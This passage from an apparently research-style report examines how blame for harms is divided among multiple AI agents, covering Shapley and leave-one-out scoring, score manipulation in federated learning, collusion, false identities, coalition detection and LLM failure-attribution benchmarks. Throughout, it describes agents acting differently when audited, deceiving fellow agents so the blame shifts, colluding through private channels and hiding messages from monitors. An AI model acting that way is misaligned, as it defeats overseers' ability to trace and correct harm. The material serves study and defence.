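Adding up the scores over many payments doesn't help. If R1 refuses in the same situation, nothing is lost and its score is 0 − (−10p) = 10p. It approves with probability p and refuses with probability 1 − p, so its average score is

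p × [−10(1 − p)] + (1 − p) × 10p = 0

This holds for every value of p, so the average cannot tell a careful agent from a dishonest one.

Learning more about the agent can even make the result worse. Suppose R1 refuses almost every suspicious invoice but always approves those from one supplier, its accomplice. An investigator who considers all suspicious invoices will estimate a low p and blame R1 for nearly the whole loss. One who discovers the secret rule has the strongest evidence against R1, but will set p to 1 for that supplier, which reduces R1's score to 0.

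### A fixed norm as the baseline

One fix is to compare what R1 did with what a reviewer should have done. If reviewers are required to refuse such a payment, the baseline is 0 and R1 scores −10, however it usually behaves. This is a difference reward with the required action as the default.

However, someone must already have set the norm, and it must apply to agents that belong to different principals. Common practice is a poor substitute. If reviewers approve 90% of such payments on average, using that average as the baseline gives every pivotal reviewer a score of −1, including one that approves everything. Careless agents would then escape blame because the others in their group were careless too.

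The norm must also account for what the agent could have known. A careful reviewer fooled by a good forgery should score 0, but a reviewer that never opened the file should not. A record of what each reviewer examined would distinguish the two cases, but a dishonest reviewer may have written its own record and could have falsified it.

Two of the earlier problems remain even with a perfect norm. If all three reviewers approve, none of them is pivotal, so all three still score 0. And where agents respond to one another, a norm for R1 specifies only what R1 should have done, so the investigator still has to work out how R2 and R3 would have reacted.

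### Conduct that changes under audit

To work out those reactions, an investigator may rerun the agents, but this can mislead if an agent behaves differently when checked. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the example of two agents with undetectable backdoors, hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The agents secretly coordinate through a message board to deceive a user, while an overseer sees nothing wrong. An audit without the trigger would show only their harmless behaviour.

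Such an agent can do more than hide its own role. Suppose R2 votes first, R1 sees R2's vote before voting, and R3 votes without seeing either. All three approve the fraudulent payment. R1 is working for the fraudster and would have approved whatever R2 did, so R1 and R3 would have approved the payment even if R2 had refused, and it would still have gone out. R2's true leave-one-out score is therefore 0.

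The investigator now replays the episode with R2 refusing. R1 recognises the audit and refuses too. Only R3 approves, so the payment stops and R2 appears to have caused the whole loss of 10. When the investigator replays it with R1 refusing, R2 and R3 still approve, so R1's score is 0. R1 has moved all the blame to R2 by refusing during the audit.

More replays would only repeat the error. The investigator needs to test the same model in the same state, with nothing in its input that reveals the test. Access normally depends on the agent's operator, and a dishonest operator could supply a better-behaved model. Blackstone consistency, which assigns the lowest blame compatible with the evidence, protects R2 only if the investigator still considers R1's real policy possible.

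Good conduct in the past can also mislead. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) proposes to tolerate and detect malicious agents by giving every agent a credibility score between 0 and 1. The system learns this score from the agent's earlier work and uses it when combining the team's answers. This should help against an agent that is regularly unreliable, but an agent that answers honestly until an important question arrives could still have a high score when it lies.

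### Getting another agent to do it

A deceptive agent may not need to take the harmful step itself. Suppose R1 falsely tells R2 that it has confirmed the supplier's bank details by phone. R2 relies on this and approves the payment, R3 approves carelessly, and R1 votes to refuse. If the investigator scores only the votes, R2 and R3 are both pivotal and score −10. R1 scores 0 and can point out that it voted against the payment.

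To find R1's contribution, the investigator has to treat the message as an action and replay what followed without it. If R2 would then have refused, R1 also scores −10, so the scores don't distinguish the deceiver from the agent it deceived.

R1's score also depends on what its false statement is compared with. If R2 would have approved after hearing nothing but refused after an honest "I haven't checked", R1 scores 0 compared with silence and −10 compared with the honest answer. Judging the agents against a norm works better here. If the rules allowed R2 to rely on a colleague's confirmation, R2 did nothing wrong, but R1 made a false statement. The calculation still cannot show whether R1 lied or made a mistake.

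### Participants who manipulated their scores

Researchers have tested manipulation of contribution scores in federated learning, where several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own data and shares only its changes to the model, called an update. If rewards depend on a contribution score, participants have a motive to manipulate it.

In *ACE*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first attack of this kind. A participant with poor data submitted updates that imitated the group's progress instead of updates that reflected its own data. The attack worked against five scoring methods, including a leave-one-out score and one based on the Shapley value. In one test, the lowest-ranked of ten participants rose to second place. In other tests, with 10 to 50 participants, the attacker ranked first in 14 of 18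 settings.

Sometimes a small increase in the attacker's measured contribution was enough to change its rank. In one setting with ten participants and evenly divided data, its share of the total rose from 9.9% to 10.5%, which took it from last place to first. The shared model stayed about as accurate as before, so its accuracy didn't reveal the attack. Xu and colleagues tried six countermeasures and judged them inadequate.

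Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, designed attacks against leave-one-out and Shapley-type scores. One of five participants tried to raise its own score. Across several rounds combined, its Shapley-type score rose by an average of 236% when the participants had similar data and by 39% when their data differed. Its leave-one-out score rose by thousands of per cent, but it started close to zero.

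These updates also improved the shared model, and Pejo and colleagues concede that the attacker deserved its higher score by the agreed measure. The attacker had found a way to do well on the test, and the score could not distinguish this from having useful data.

A second attack lowered the score of a chosen rival. It worked best when the rival's data differed from everyone else's, because the attacker could then lower that score more selectively. But the attacker's own score always fell further than the rival's, so the attack would be a poor way to make an innocent participant look like the worst offender. Repeating the attack also damaged the shared model badly enough for ordinary performance monitoring to reveal it.

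Both attacks assume a participant that knows at least some of the test data and sees the others' updates before sending its own. Pejo and colleagues call this a hypothetical worst case. Xu and colleagues' attacker needed neither advantage, so their results are stronger evidence that manipulation is practical.

A score based on results may also fail to single out an attacker whose attempt the system blocked, as another experiment by Pejo and colleagues shows. They had one participant train on wrong labels. With ordinary averaging, its Shapley-type score was 0.192. When the server used a filter called Zeno, which keeps only the updates that appear most helpful, the score was 0.210, slightly above those of the four honest participants. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so they don't show that the filter favours attackers.

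A simpler score, based on how closely each update resembled the group's combined update, consistently ranked this attacker last. However, Xu and colleagues prove that their attack, which imitates the group, can always raise this kind of score, so a more careful attacker than this one may score well.

### False reports and the cost of catching them

Sometimes the participants calculate the scores themselves. In peer-to-peer federated learning, no central server sees every update, so each participant assesses itself and its neighbours. *TRIP-Shapley* (Anada, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) sends these assessments to a coordinator, which combines them without seeing the models and so has to rely on the participants' own accounts.

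Anada and colleagues tested two kinds of false report among 25 participants. Dishonest participants inflated the scores they reported or sent their neighbours a deliberately worsened version of the model they had before training. The score measures improvement over that earlier model, which is the counterfactual baseline, so a worse baseline made their contribution look larger.

When data were evenly distributed, the dishonest participants' combined score rose to as much as 4.02 times its honest value under TRIP-Shapley without defences, and 8.13 times under an earlier method called DICE. With uneven data, the score without defences reached 158.9 times its honest value.

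To counter this, the coordinator compares what different participants report about the same neighbour and replaces reports that stand out. Participants also check the earlier models they receive for suspiciously poor performance. With evenly distributed data, these defences kept the inflation below 2.22, so dishonest participants could still gain a lot.

The check on reports caught every dishonest participant in the tests. When dishonest participants inflated only their own scores, it flagged no honest reports. When they vouched for one another, it also wrongly flagged six or seven honest reports per round, or about 7 of 22 when three participants were dishonest. Anada and colleagues have not measured how much this distorted the honest participants' final scores. This error rate might be tolerable when dividing a reward, but it would be alarming when identifying culprits.

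The defences also depend on an honest coordinator and an honest majority in every participant's immediate neighbourhood. Anada and colleagues did not test attackers that adapt their lies to avoid detection.

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score participants without letting them report on themselves. It considers systems that hide individual updates to protect privacy, where only the participant itself can compute its leave-one-out score. The proposed alternative, Everybody-Else, calculates each participant's score from reports by all the others. Each reporter compares the full group's result with the reporter's own result alone, and compares the result of the group without the reporter with the starting model. Both comparisons measure the effect of a group that includes the participant being assessed, so averaging them gives an indirect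 estimate of that participant's contribution.

Participants then cannot directly change their own scores, but they can still lower others' scores by giving false reports. In one test with six participants, a single participant's reports accounted for 13% to 31% of another's score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest using the median of the reports or looking for anomalies, but leave this for future work.

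Everybody-Else also gives credit to participants that contributed nothing. In an example from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, A adds nothing to any group, B always adds 1 and C always adds 2, for a total of 3. The Shapley values are 0, 1 and 2. Everybody-Else gives 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so A receives a quarter of the total. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider this a minor drawback in federated learning, where a participant that does no useful work can disguise the fact anyway. If the total were a loss to be divided as blame, A would bear a quarter of it despite having no part in the harm. The method's protection against manipulation also assumes that participants don't collude or use false identities.

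## What do collusion, false identities and changing coalitions do to blame?

The Shapley formula divides a harm among a list of players, so someone has to decide who the players are before calculating blame. On a network where agents can secretly act together or appear under several names, that list is in dispute, and changing it changes everybody's blame even though the votes and the payment stay the same.

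### Two agents that act as one

When the three reviewers who all approved a fraudulent payment that needed two approvals are scored separately, each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. If it then emerges that R1 and R2 had agreed in advance to vote together, the investigator should treat them as one player with two votes. This player can pass the payment alone, whether it arrives before or after R3, so its Shapley value is 1. R3's value is 0, because one vote can't pass the payment alone and the pair doesn't need it.

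The colluders' blame therefore rises from 2/3 to 1 once the investigator knows about the agreement. As long as they keep it secret, R3 carries the missing third. (Even with a score of 0, R3 may still have breached its duty.)

Exposing collusion doesn't always raise the colluders' blame. If the payment had needed all three approvals, R1 and R2 would again have received 2/3 of the blame in total when scored separately. Scored as one player, they would have been as indispensable as R3, so the pair and R3 would each have received 1/2. R3's blame would have risen from 1/3 to 1/2 because the other two agents conspired, which is hard to defend.

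The form of the agreement also matters. Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, compared two forms. In a proxy agreement, one player takes over the other's vote. In an association agreement, whichever of the two joins a group first brings both votes. Haller found that where everyone has one vote, a proxy agreement can't reduce the pair's combined Shapley value, except in trivial cases such as the unanimity rule above. An association agreement does reduce it if the required majority is high enough.

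When four of five reviewers must approve, reviewers R1 and R2 have a combined value of 0.4 if they are scored separately. If R1 casts both votes, the pair's value rises to 0.5, because R1 decides the outcome when it arrives third or fourth of the four remaining players, which is half the time. If either of them can commit both votes, the pair's value falls to 0.3, because the first to arrive decides the outcome only when two or three of the other reviewers are already there, which happens in 3 cases out of 10. Even after proving that R1 and R2 colluded, an investigator needs to know how their agreement worked to tell whether their blame should go up or down.

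### Why no rule can ignore collusion

Ideally, a pair's total score would stay the same whether or not they collude. Game theorists call this property collusion neutrality. The Banzhaf value, the version of the Banzhaf index that gave each reviewer 1/2, has it. R1 and R2 have a combined value of 1 whether they are scored separately or as one player. But scoring them as one player lowers R3's value from 1/2 to 0, so the total for all three reviewers falls from 3/2 to 1. *Collusion, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* shows that, with more than two players, the Banzhaf value is the only one that satisfies both collusion neutrality and the dummy player axiom. Under that axiom, a player that adds no more to any group than it could achieve alone receives exactly that amount.

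The Banzhaf value is collusion-neutral, but the shares of blame it assigns need not add up to the loss. Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proved that no collusion-neutral method can both assign shares that always add up to the whole loss and give 0 to every player who adds nothing to it.

The three-reviewer example shows why. If R1 and R2 collude, they can pass the payment alone and R3 adds nothing, so the pair must bear the whole loss of 1. Neutrality then requires that R1 and R2 also had a combined blame of 1 before they colluded. The same argument applies to the other two pairs. Adding up the three pairs gives 3 and counts each reviewer twice, so the total blame must be 3/2, but efficiency requires it to be 1.

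One option is to drop the rule that protects players who add nothing. In an earlier version of the work, van den Brink showed that a method that is efficient, collusion-neutral and linear (so that scores for separate harms add up) must divide every loss in proportions fixed beforehand, whatever the players did. An insurance pool works like this and could compensate the payer, but it wouldn't show who was to blame.

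The other way to avoid the contradiction is to restrict who can cooperate. Van den Brink found that it disappears if players can cooperate only along the links of a communication network with no loops. An investigator would have to know that network in advance. Three reviewers who can all message one another don't meet the condition, because their links form a loop.

### One agent under two names

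A false identity, which security researchers call a Sybil, does the reverse of merging and makes one agent into two players. Suppose agent A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a payment needs two votes. All three approve a fraudulent payment. A decides the outcome if it arrives first or second, so its blame is 2/3. B decides it only if C comes first and A last, which is one order in six, so B's blame is 1/6, and C's is the same.

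Now A registers as two agents with one vote each. The investigator sees four equal players and assigns each 1/4 of the blame. A's total share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, while B's and C's shares each rise from 1/6 to 1/4. If B and C were honest reviewers fooled by a forgery, they now get more blame because A used a second identity.

On the open internet, an agent that takes a new name may also gain a new vote. If R1 joins the three-member panel a second time and the threshold stays at two, R1 can pass any payment alone. As with A, R1 should bear 2/3 of the blame but appears as two agents with 1/4 each. Adding many more names would work against R1, because with five approving names among seven it would carry 5/7 of the blame.

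*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives limits on how much an agent can change its share of pay by splitting its votes between two names. Pay is divided using the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to voting. In a game with n players, splitting can raise the agent's total share by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, or lower it by a factor of up to (n + 1)/2. An agent that wants pay would avoid the reduction, but an agent that wants to escape blame would seek it, and the limit on the reduction grows with the number of players.

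In the extreme case, nine agents have two votes each, and a decision needs 17 of the 18 votes. Every agent is indispensable, so each has a score of 1/9. One agent then splits into two names with one vote each. The other eight agents have 16 votes, so either name can supply the seventeenth, and neither is indispensable. The agent has deliberately created overdetermination. Its total score falls to 1/45, a fifth of what it was, and the score of each of the other eight rises from about 0.111 to 0.122.

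Splitting can also backfire. If a decision needs all six votes of three two-vote agents, an agent that splits in two raises its total share of the blame from 1/3 to 1/2. Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can gain by splitting is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because the problem is easy when the numbers of votes are small, and anyone can check a panel of four by hand.

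The manipulator's best choice also depends on which formula the investigator will use. Suppose one agent has two votes, four others have one each, and a decision needs five. If the first agent splits into two identities with one vote each, its combined Shapley–Shubik index falls from 2/5 to 1/3. Aziz and colleagues also use a Banzhaf index scaled so that the shares add up to 1, and the same split raises the agent's share on that index from 5/17 to 1/3. The unscaled Banzhaf value stays at 5/16, as collusion neutrality requires, but scaling removes that neutrality.

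Several agents may split into false identities at once. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that large players who split can't push their combined Shapley–Shubik index above twice their proportion of the votes. This limits how much blame they could end up with. How much blame they could shed matters more here, but on that the paper offers only a conjecture supported by experiments.

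An agent can also gain a second vote by hijacking another agent, which Aziz and colleagues call annexation. They found that annexing another player always benefits the annexer under the Shapley–Shubik index. So if the investigator finds out that R1 has taken control of R2, R1's blame rises from 1/3 to 1, which seems right. The scaled Banzhaf index is less reliable, because annexation can lower the annexer's share. Under this index, taking over a small player can also add more to the annexer's share than taking over a big one, which is how an earlier result in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2009) was later described.

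### Scoring capabilities instead of names

If names are unreliable, one could score something that stays the same when names change. Conitzer, Sandholm and colleagues identified three ways to manipulate a division of gains where nobody can verify identities: one agent can pose as many, many can pose as one, and an agent can hide some of its skills. Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, therefore assign the scores to skills, a term they use broadly enough to include resources. An agent receives the sum of the scores of its skills, under however many names it declares them. The score of skill s is

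π(s, S) = v(S) × sh(s, T) / Σ_t sh(t, T)

T is the set of all skills any agent might have, S is the set of skills the agents have declared, and sh(s, T) is the ordinary Shapley value of s when every skill in T is present. The sum runs over the skills in S. The method calculates the shares once, for the complete set, and scales them up when some skills are missing.

If each vote in the example with agent A counts as a skill, each of the four votes scores 1/4, and A gets 1/2 whether it registers once or twice. False names no longer affect the result because the method ignores joint control altogether. But this gives A the same 1/2 that it obtained by cheating, rather than the 2/3 that reflected its control of two votes. Similarly, R1 and R2 stay at 2/3 between them even after the investigator has proved that they colluded.

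The formula of Ohta and colleagues is also weak against hidden skills when the score is blame. Suppose a fraudulent transfer needs access key a together with either key b or key c, so the keys' Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. An agent holding b and c scores 1/3. If it admits only to having b, the ordinary Shapley value treats a and b as equals and gives the agent 1/2, so an agent that is being paid gains by hiding c. Ohta and colleagues' formula gives it 1/5 instead. They prove that hiding a skill never increases an agent's score. That guarantee suits pay but not blame, because a culprit can cut its blame from 1/3 to 1/5 by concealing c.

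Another theorem in the paper is more worrying for innocent agents, because it shows that no method can divide the exact total, resist the hiding of skills and always give 0 to a skill that adds nothing to those present. Suppose the skills are keys, and an account opens with either keys 1 and 2 or keys 3 and 4. The holders of keys 1, 2 and 4 are present when someone empties it. Key 4 is useless without key 3, but the formula gives it 1/3 of the total, the same as keys 1 and 2, because all four keys have equal Shapley values in the complete set.

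This method requires knowing in advance every skill an agent might have and what every combination of skills can achieve. Each skill must also be unique, so that two names can't both declare it. A fixed stock of voting rights would meet these conditions, but the ability to write a convincing message would not, since any number of agents can have it.

### When the investigator knows the groups

The mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to known groups. It averages only over orders in which members of the same group arrive consecutively. If R1 and R2 form a group and R3 is on its own, there are four such orders. R1 casts the decisive second vote in two of them and R2 in the other two, so the Owen values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The group's total of 1 is the same as if the two reviewers were merged into one player, but the Owen value also divides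 that total between them. Applied to A's two names, it gives each name 1/3 and restores 1/6 to each of B and C.

This is probably the best repair once someone has established which agents belong together, but it is dangerous before then. Suppose R1's real partner was R3, but the investigator groups R1 with R2 because their votes look similar. The honest R2's share of the blame rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the share of R3, who took part in the fraud, falls to 0.

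Averaging over the possibilities does not help either. If each of the three pairs is equally likely to be guilty, each reviewer's average Owen value is 1/3, the same score the investigator had before considering collusion. Blackstone's rule is more cautious and gives each agent the lowest blame that fits the evidence. Under this rule every reviewer gets 0, because each is the outsider in one of the three cases.

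### When the partners change

A group may also have no fixed membership. Suppose three fraudulent payments go out in a month, each with exactly two approvals.

| Payment | R1 | R2 | R3 | Blame (R1, R2, R3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approves | approves | refuses | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 2 | approves | refuses | approves | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 3 | refuses | approves | approves | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

Each reviewer approves twice and refuses once, each pair approves together once, and each reviewer's total blame is 1. These totals are equally consistent with three colluding reviewers who take turns and with three careless reviewers who have never exchanged a message. A search for pairs that repeatedly approve together would find none.

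A ring can also use its rota to choose who takes the blame. If the first two payments are worth $10,000 each and the third is worth $100,000, R1's share of the loss is $10,000 and the others' shares are $55,000 each. R1 has the lowest share because it refused the largest payment, even though it may have planned the scheme. If the ring divides the money equally, a share of $40,000 each would be more accurate.

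The sequence of votes contains information that the totals leave out. Suppose careless reviewers each approve a fraudulent payment two times in three, independently of one another. Among the payments that go out, 60% would have exactly two approvals. The chance that three in a row have exactly two approvals, from a different pair each time, is about 5%. That is far too common to justify an accusation, particularly if an investigator has looked through hundreds of panels. But the chance that 30 in a row have exactly two approvals is less than one in a million. A ring that expected this test could add a third approval now and then.

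Timing might also help. If the reviewer who refuses always does so after two approvals have arrived, its refusals don't hinder the fraudster. But an innocent reviewer may simply be slow, and copies of one model can make the same mistakes at the same time without communicating.

A message assigning the next refusal to R1 would be much stronger evidence of an agreement. But agents can hide communication from monitors, so a log without such a message doesn't rule one out.

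Shortly before the third payment, an operator who controls the panel could replace R3 with a reviewer that will refuse it. R1 should approve no more often than it usually does in such cases if it acts independently, but may supply the missing approval if it belongs to a ring. One such test proves little, but the operator could repeat it with different reviewers, provided the ring doesn't notice.

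### Finding coalitions with designed games

Xu, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*, turned this kind of intervention into a systematic search. They give agents games in which partners and strangers have reason to behave differently, and infer who belongs together from what the agents do. Their basic test for two agents, x and y, is a version of the prisoner's dilemma:

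| | y cooperates | y defects |
|---|---|---|
| x cooperates | x gets 3, y gets 3 | x gets 0, y gets 5 |
| x defects | x gets 5, y gets 0 | x gets 1, y gets 1 |

The operator announces that the default is for both agents to defect and watches whether either departs from it. Strangers have no reason to switch, because an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. Partners who pool their payoffs get 2 if both defect and 6 if both cooperate, so they switch.

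Testing every pair among 100 agents this way would take 4,950 games. The Iterative Grouping algorithm needs at most n log₂ n + 3n games for n agents, or 964 for 100. It has one agent play the test against many others at once and adds up the payoffs. If nobody departs from the default, the agent has no partner in that group; otherwise, the algorithm halves the group and tests again until it finds a partner.

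In an example with six agents, agents 1, 2 and 4 form a coalition. The algorithm first tests agent 1 against the other five and detects a departure. It then tests agent 1 against agents 2 and 3 and detects another, so it tests agent 1 against agent 2 alone, which identifies agent 2 as a member. Another round of halving finds agent 4. A final test against agents 3, 5 and 6 detects nothing, so the coalition is complete.

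No algorithm could do much better with this little information. Each game gives one yes-or-no answer, and 100 agents can form about 4.8 × 10^115 different sets of coalitions, so any method needs at least 385 answers to tell them all apart. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) also lets the operator see which agents want to depart from the default, not only whether any do. The number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

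An operator can seldom choose payoffs freely, so Xu, Ling and Fang also adapted the method to auctions. Each bidder has a personal reserve price, the least it must pay, and the auctioneer can change only these reserves. Partners can exploit the differences by letting the one with the lower reserve buy the item and pass it on to the other. The search takes about 4.16 n log₂ n auctions when n is large, and the experimental results agree with the theory.

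The guarantees depend on strong assumptions about the agents. Each agent belongs to exactly one coalition, and the members of a coalition maximise their combined payoff. An agent that works with R2 on Monday and R3 on Tuesday doesn't fit this model. A coalition that recognises the test can hide by defecting, and it may be willing to accept 2 instead of 6 to do so. Two unconnected agents that cooperate out of habit would look like partners. Even a correct result describes the coalitions at the time of the test, which may differ from those that existed when the harm occurred.

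### Collusion in words and in actions

An investigator who can't design the game has to judge what the agents said and did. Agents that share a message board can use it for their own aims, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for auditing teams of language-model agents that measures what they say separately from what they do. In its three environments, agents schedule hospital patients and supplies, divide up software tasks or arrange meetings. They discuss a plan, and then each agent chooses its actions.

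Another language model reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5. The measure of action uses regret, the extra reward an agent could have earned by choosing its own best action while everyone else acted as they did. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. If outsiders each missed out on 0.4 and members on 0.1, the advantage is 0.3. Because the reward function is explicit, Nakamura and colleagues can calculate these alternatives without running the agents again.

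They gave two agents in a team a private channel and compared the same team's results with and without it. The two agents had only their ordinary instructions in one condition and instructions to maximise their combined reward in the other. The percentages below correspond to 11, 2, 15 and 15 of the 19 models tested.

| Instructions to the pair | Models whose advantage rose | Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 |
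|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence for this. If the private channel had no effect, each model's advantage would still rise about half the time by chance, and at least 11 of the 19 would show a rise about a third of the time. The count of 15 with the explicit instruction is much more convincing, because 15 or more would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

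The more useful finding for attribution is that agents' words and actions often didn't match. Models whose messages looked more collusive did not tend to gain a bigger advantage. The correlation was −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with the instruction to favour the pair, both too weak to mean much with 19 models. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but then often didn't act on them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An investigator relying on the transcript could blame these agents for a harm they discussed but didn't cause, and miss a pair that gained from coordination without saying anything suspicious.

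The team's overall result can be just as misleading. In the hospital environment, some coalitions had instructions to benefit themselves without lowering the team's total reward. When the coalition included the agent that distributes supplies, the whole team's regret was between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as with honest agents, while the coalition's own regret was 0.02 to 0.08. Coalitions containing only hospital departments had less control over resources, and their regret was 0.2 to 0.32. A credit method that starts from the team's loss would have almost nothing to divide in the first case, even though the coalition was pursuing its own interests.

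Colosseum requires the auditor to already know which agents form the coalition, so it doesn't find the colluders. Trying every pair among 20 agents would mean calculating 190 advantages, and some pair would always have the largest, if only by luck.

Signals from inside the agents' models could narrow the search. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced the NARCBench benchmark to test methods that use these signals to complement transcript reading. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, used it to test a method that needs no labelled examples of collusion. In 99% of the runs where it detected collusion, the method separated the colluding pair from the other agents but didn't establish which side was colluding. In a team of four, the investigator would still have to work out which of two pairs was guilty.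 The method also requires access to every agent's model, which an operator whose agent is under suspicion has reason to refuse.

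## How well can the culprit be found by reading the logs?

Few investigators can inspect every agent's model, but most can get at least part of a log, an ordered record of what the agents wrote and did. Researchers studying failure attribution test how well a program, often a language model acting as a judge, can use such a log to find the agent and step responsible for a failure.

### The earliest decisive error

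Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its current form. They call a step a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a formula. Let τ be the failed run, and let τ(i) be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step i had acted correctly. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The step to find is

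i* = min { i : Z(τ(i)) = 0 }

and the culprit is the agent that acted at step i*. Several steps may meet the condition, so the formula takes the earliest.

When a harm is overdetermined, the log contains no decisive error, meaning no single step whose correction would have prevented the harm. Suppose all three reviewers approve a fraudulent payment, one after another and without seeing each other's votes. Correcting any one approval leaves two, which is still enough for the payment to go through.

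Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. This definition does identify a culprit here, but it is whichever reviewer voted second, because the remaining reviewers could have stopped the payment until that vote was cast. If the same three approvals had arrived in a different order, a different reviewer could be the culprit.

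The definitions also differ in how they treat agents that check others' work. Suppose an agent submits a forged invoice and the only reviewer responsible for catching forgeries approves it. Zhang and colleagues' definition makes the submission the decisive error. Chen and colleagues regard a mistake as recoverable until the responsible checker misses it, so they would blame the reviewer. That makes sense for a developer, who may gain more from fixing the check than from fixing the agent that made the mistake. But in a fraud, it means blaming the reviewer that was deceived instead of the agent that submitted the forgery.

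### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed tasks into a benchmark called Who&When. Most of the tasks are questions that require web research and several steps of reasoning. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed by hand, and some of them exceed 100 steps. Experts judged which agent was responsible and which step was decisive in each log. They did not rerun the tasks, so a method's accuracy on Who&When measures how often its answers match the experts'.

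The judge, GPT-4o, read the logs in three formats. In the first, it received the whole log at once. In the second, it received the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step it considered decisive. In the third, a binary search, it picked which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained.

Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step worked best for finding the step at fault, but was right only 14.2% of the time. These were the field's starting figures in 2025. Accuracy in finding the step fell as logs grew longer, from about 15% in logs of around ten steps to almost zero in logs of around 100.

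The gap between the two figures matters in a dispute because a judge can name the right agent but cite the wrong step as evidence. Teams are often small enough that a guess has a good chance of naming the right agent. Steps are harder to guess, yet some judges did worse than guessing. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the shorter logs without giving the judge the correct answer to the task. GPT-4o, reading each whole log at once, found 11.9% of the steps, while picking steps at random found 15.1%.

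### What the judge can see

The logs in Who&When contain the agents' outputs, but not the instructions and messages each agent received. According to Chen and colleagues, this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to settle reliably. If an agent gives a wrong figure, the log may not show whether the agent misread a correct source or accurately repeated a wrong one.

The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs with complete records, including each agent's inputs, its configuration and the results its tools returned. In the results below, the judge could search the record and retrieve parts of it as needed, and it had the correct answer to the task.

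| What the judge had | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Complete record, with the option of rerunning from a suspect step | 67% | 33% |

The complete record helped far more than the option to rerun. Without the correct answer, the score with a complete record fell to 59% for agents and 26% for steps. Even experts with full records found steps harder to identify than agents. Before they discussed their labels, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps.

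Chen and colleagues argue that logs containing only outputs are of limited practical value, because developers can normally see everything in a system they want to repair. An investigator of a harm involving several companies' agents usually sees less. The investigator may have a complete record from one company but only the messages that another company's agent sent, so the 54% and 17% are probably closer to what the investigator would achieve by reading the logs.

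Early mistakes are particularly hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the judge located 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the log, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. A bad plan at the start may cause no visible trouble until much later, when another agent fails while carrying it out.

### Newer judges, and why they go wrong

More recent models do better with a plain prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. The models found 43 to 52% of the decisive steps in the shorter logs and 25 to 39% in the longer ones. These percentages are consistent with a held-out set of 63 shorter and 28 longer logs, so they aren't comparable with scores on the whole benchmark. With so few longer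 logs, a single one changes a score by 3.6 points, but a rise this large is still unlikely to be due to chance. The logs have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them.

Zheng and colleagues also wanted to know whether models fail because they lack the relevant information or because they don't use it. They studied seven small open models, whose internal activations they could read. They recorded each model's activations at the end of every step in a log, then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell the decisive step from the others using those activations. On new logs, they used the probe to score every step and picked the one with the highest score.

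With its best prompt, each small model found 11 to 24% of the failing steps in the shorter logs, while probes on the same models found 37 to 48%. In the longer logs, prompting found 4 to 18% and probes found 18 to 29%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers.

They then tried to get that information into the answers. They identified one group of attention heads (small components that control which parts of the text a model draws on) that tended to focus on the decisive step, and another group that strongly influenced the answer. When the model was about to answer, they took a vote among the first group and strengthened the winning step in the second. This method, which they call grafting, found more of the decisive steps than the best prompt did for all seven models, in both the shorter and the longer logs.

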